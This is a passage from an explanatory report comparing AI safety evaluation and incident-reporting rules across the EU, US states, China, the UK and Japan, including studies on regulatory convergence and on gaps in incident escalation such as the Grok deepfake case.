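| UK | No duty | No duty | AISI tests if the developer agrees |
| China | No duty to publish; company files its safety tests | No duty under the filing rules | Officials question public chatbots |
| Japan | No duty | Proposed | Voluntary |

The biggest differences are in what outside evaluators check. An evaluator under the EU's Code might find that a model can help make a pathogen. An Illinois auditor would check whether the developer had followed its own plan for detecting that ability, as METR (2026) explains. A Chinese official mainly checks whether a chatbot gives acceptable answers. A model could pass one of these checks and fail another.

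The American state laws mostly use shared terms to mean the same thing. New York adopted California's definition of a critical safety incident, according to *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026). A developer can therefore use the same test in both states to decide whether an incident counts. An earlier New York text had set the threshold at 100 deaths or serious injuries.

Two wider studies give different impressions of convergence because they measured different things. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) used public information to assess 24 countries on 22 indicators. It found that more than 40% of them had relatively stable arrangements for independent verification, but only about a quarter had such arrangements for sharing information about incidents and near misses. The indicators record whether arrangements exist more than whether they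 work. The World Internet Conference is based in China, and many contributors work for Chinese companies or institutes, though a Cambridge researcher co-led the project.

Schwab and colleagues also found that only 22% of the provisions were legally binding. About 95% of the provisions on evaluation created no enforceable duty. Ten of the 20 jurisdictions had no incident reporting duty of their own. The study does not cover the US or China, and its data end in July 2026, before Japan proposed its new duties.

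Even laws with different definitions can miss the same incidents. In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) designed a test for deciding which AI incidents need an international response and applied it to ten real or adapted cases. They found that both the EU and California mostly wait for harm to occur and judge each incident separately. At the peak, xAI's Grok produced about 6,700 nonconsensual deepfake images an hour. Together these images did serious harm, although each might look too minor to report.

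The researchers chose the cases and designed the test themselves, so the results show where the definitions have gaps but not how often regulators miss something. If countries agreed on a single rule that used either definition, they would all have that definition's gaps. One solution is to combine incidents that have the same cause, as EU financial regulation already requires firms to do for computer incidents.
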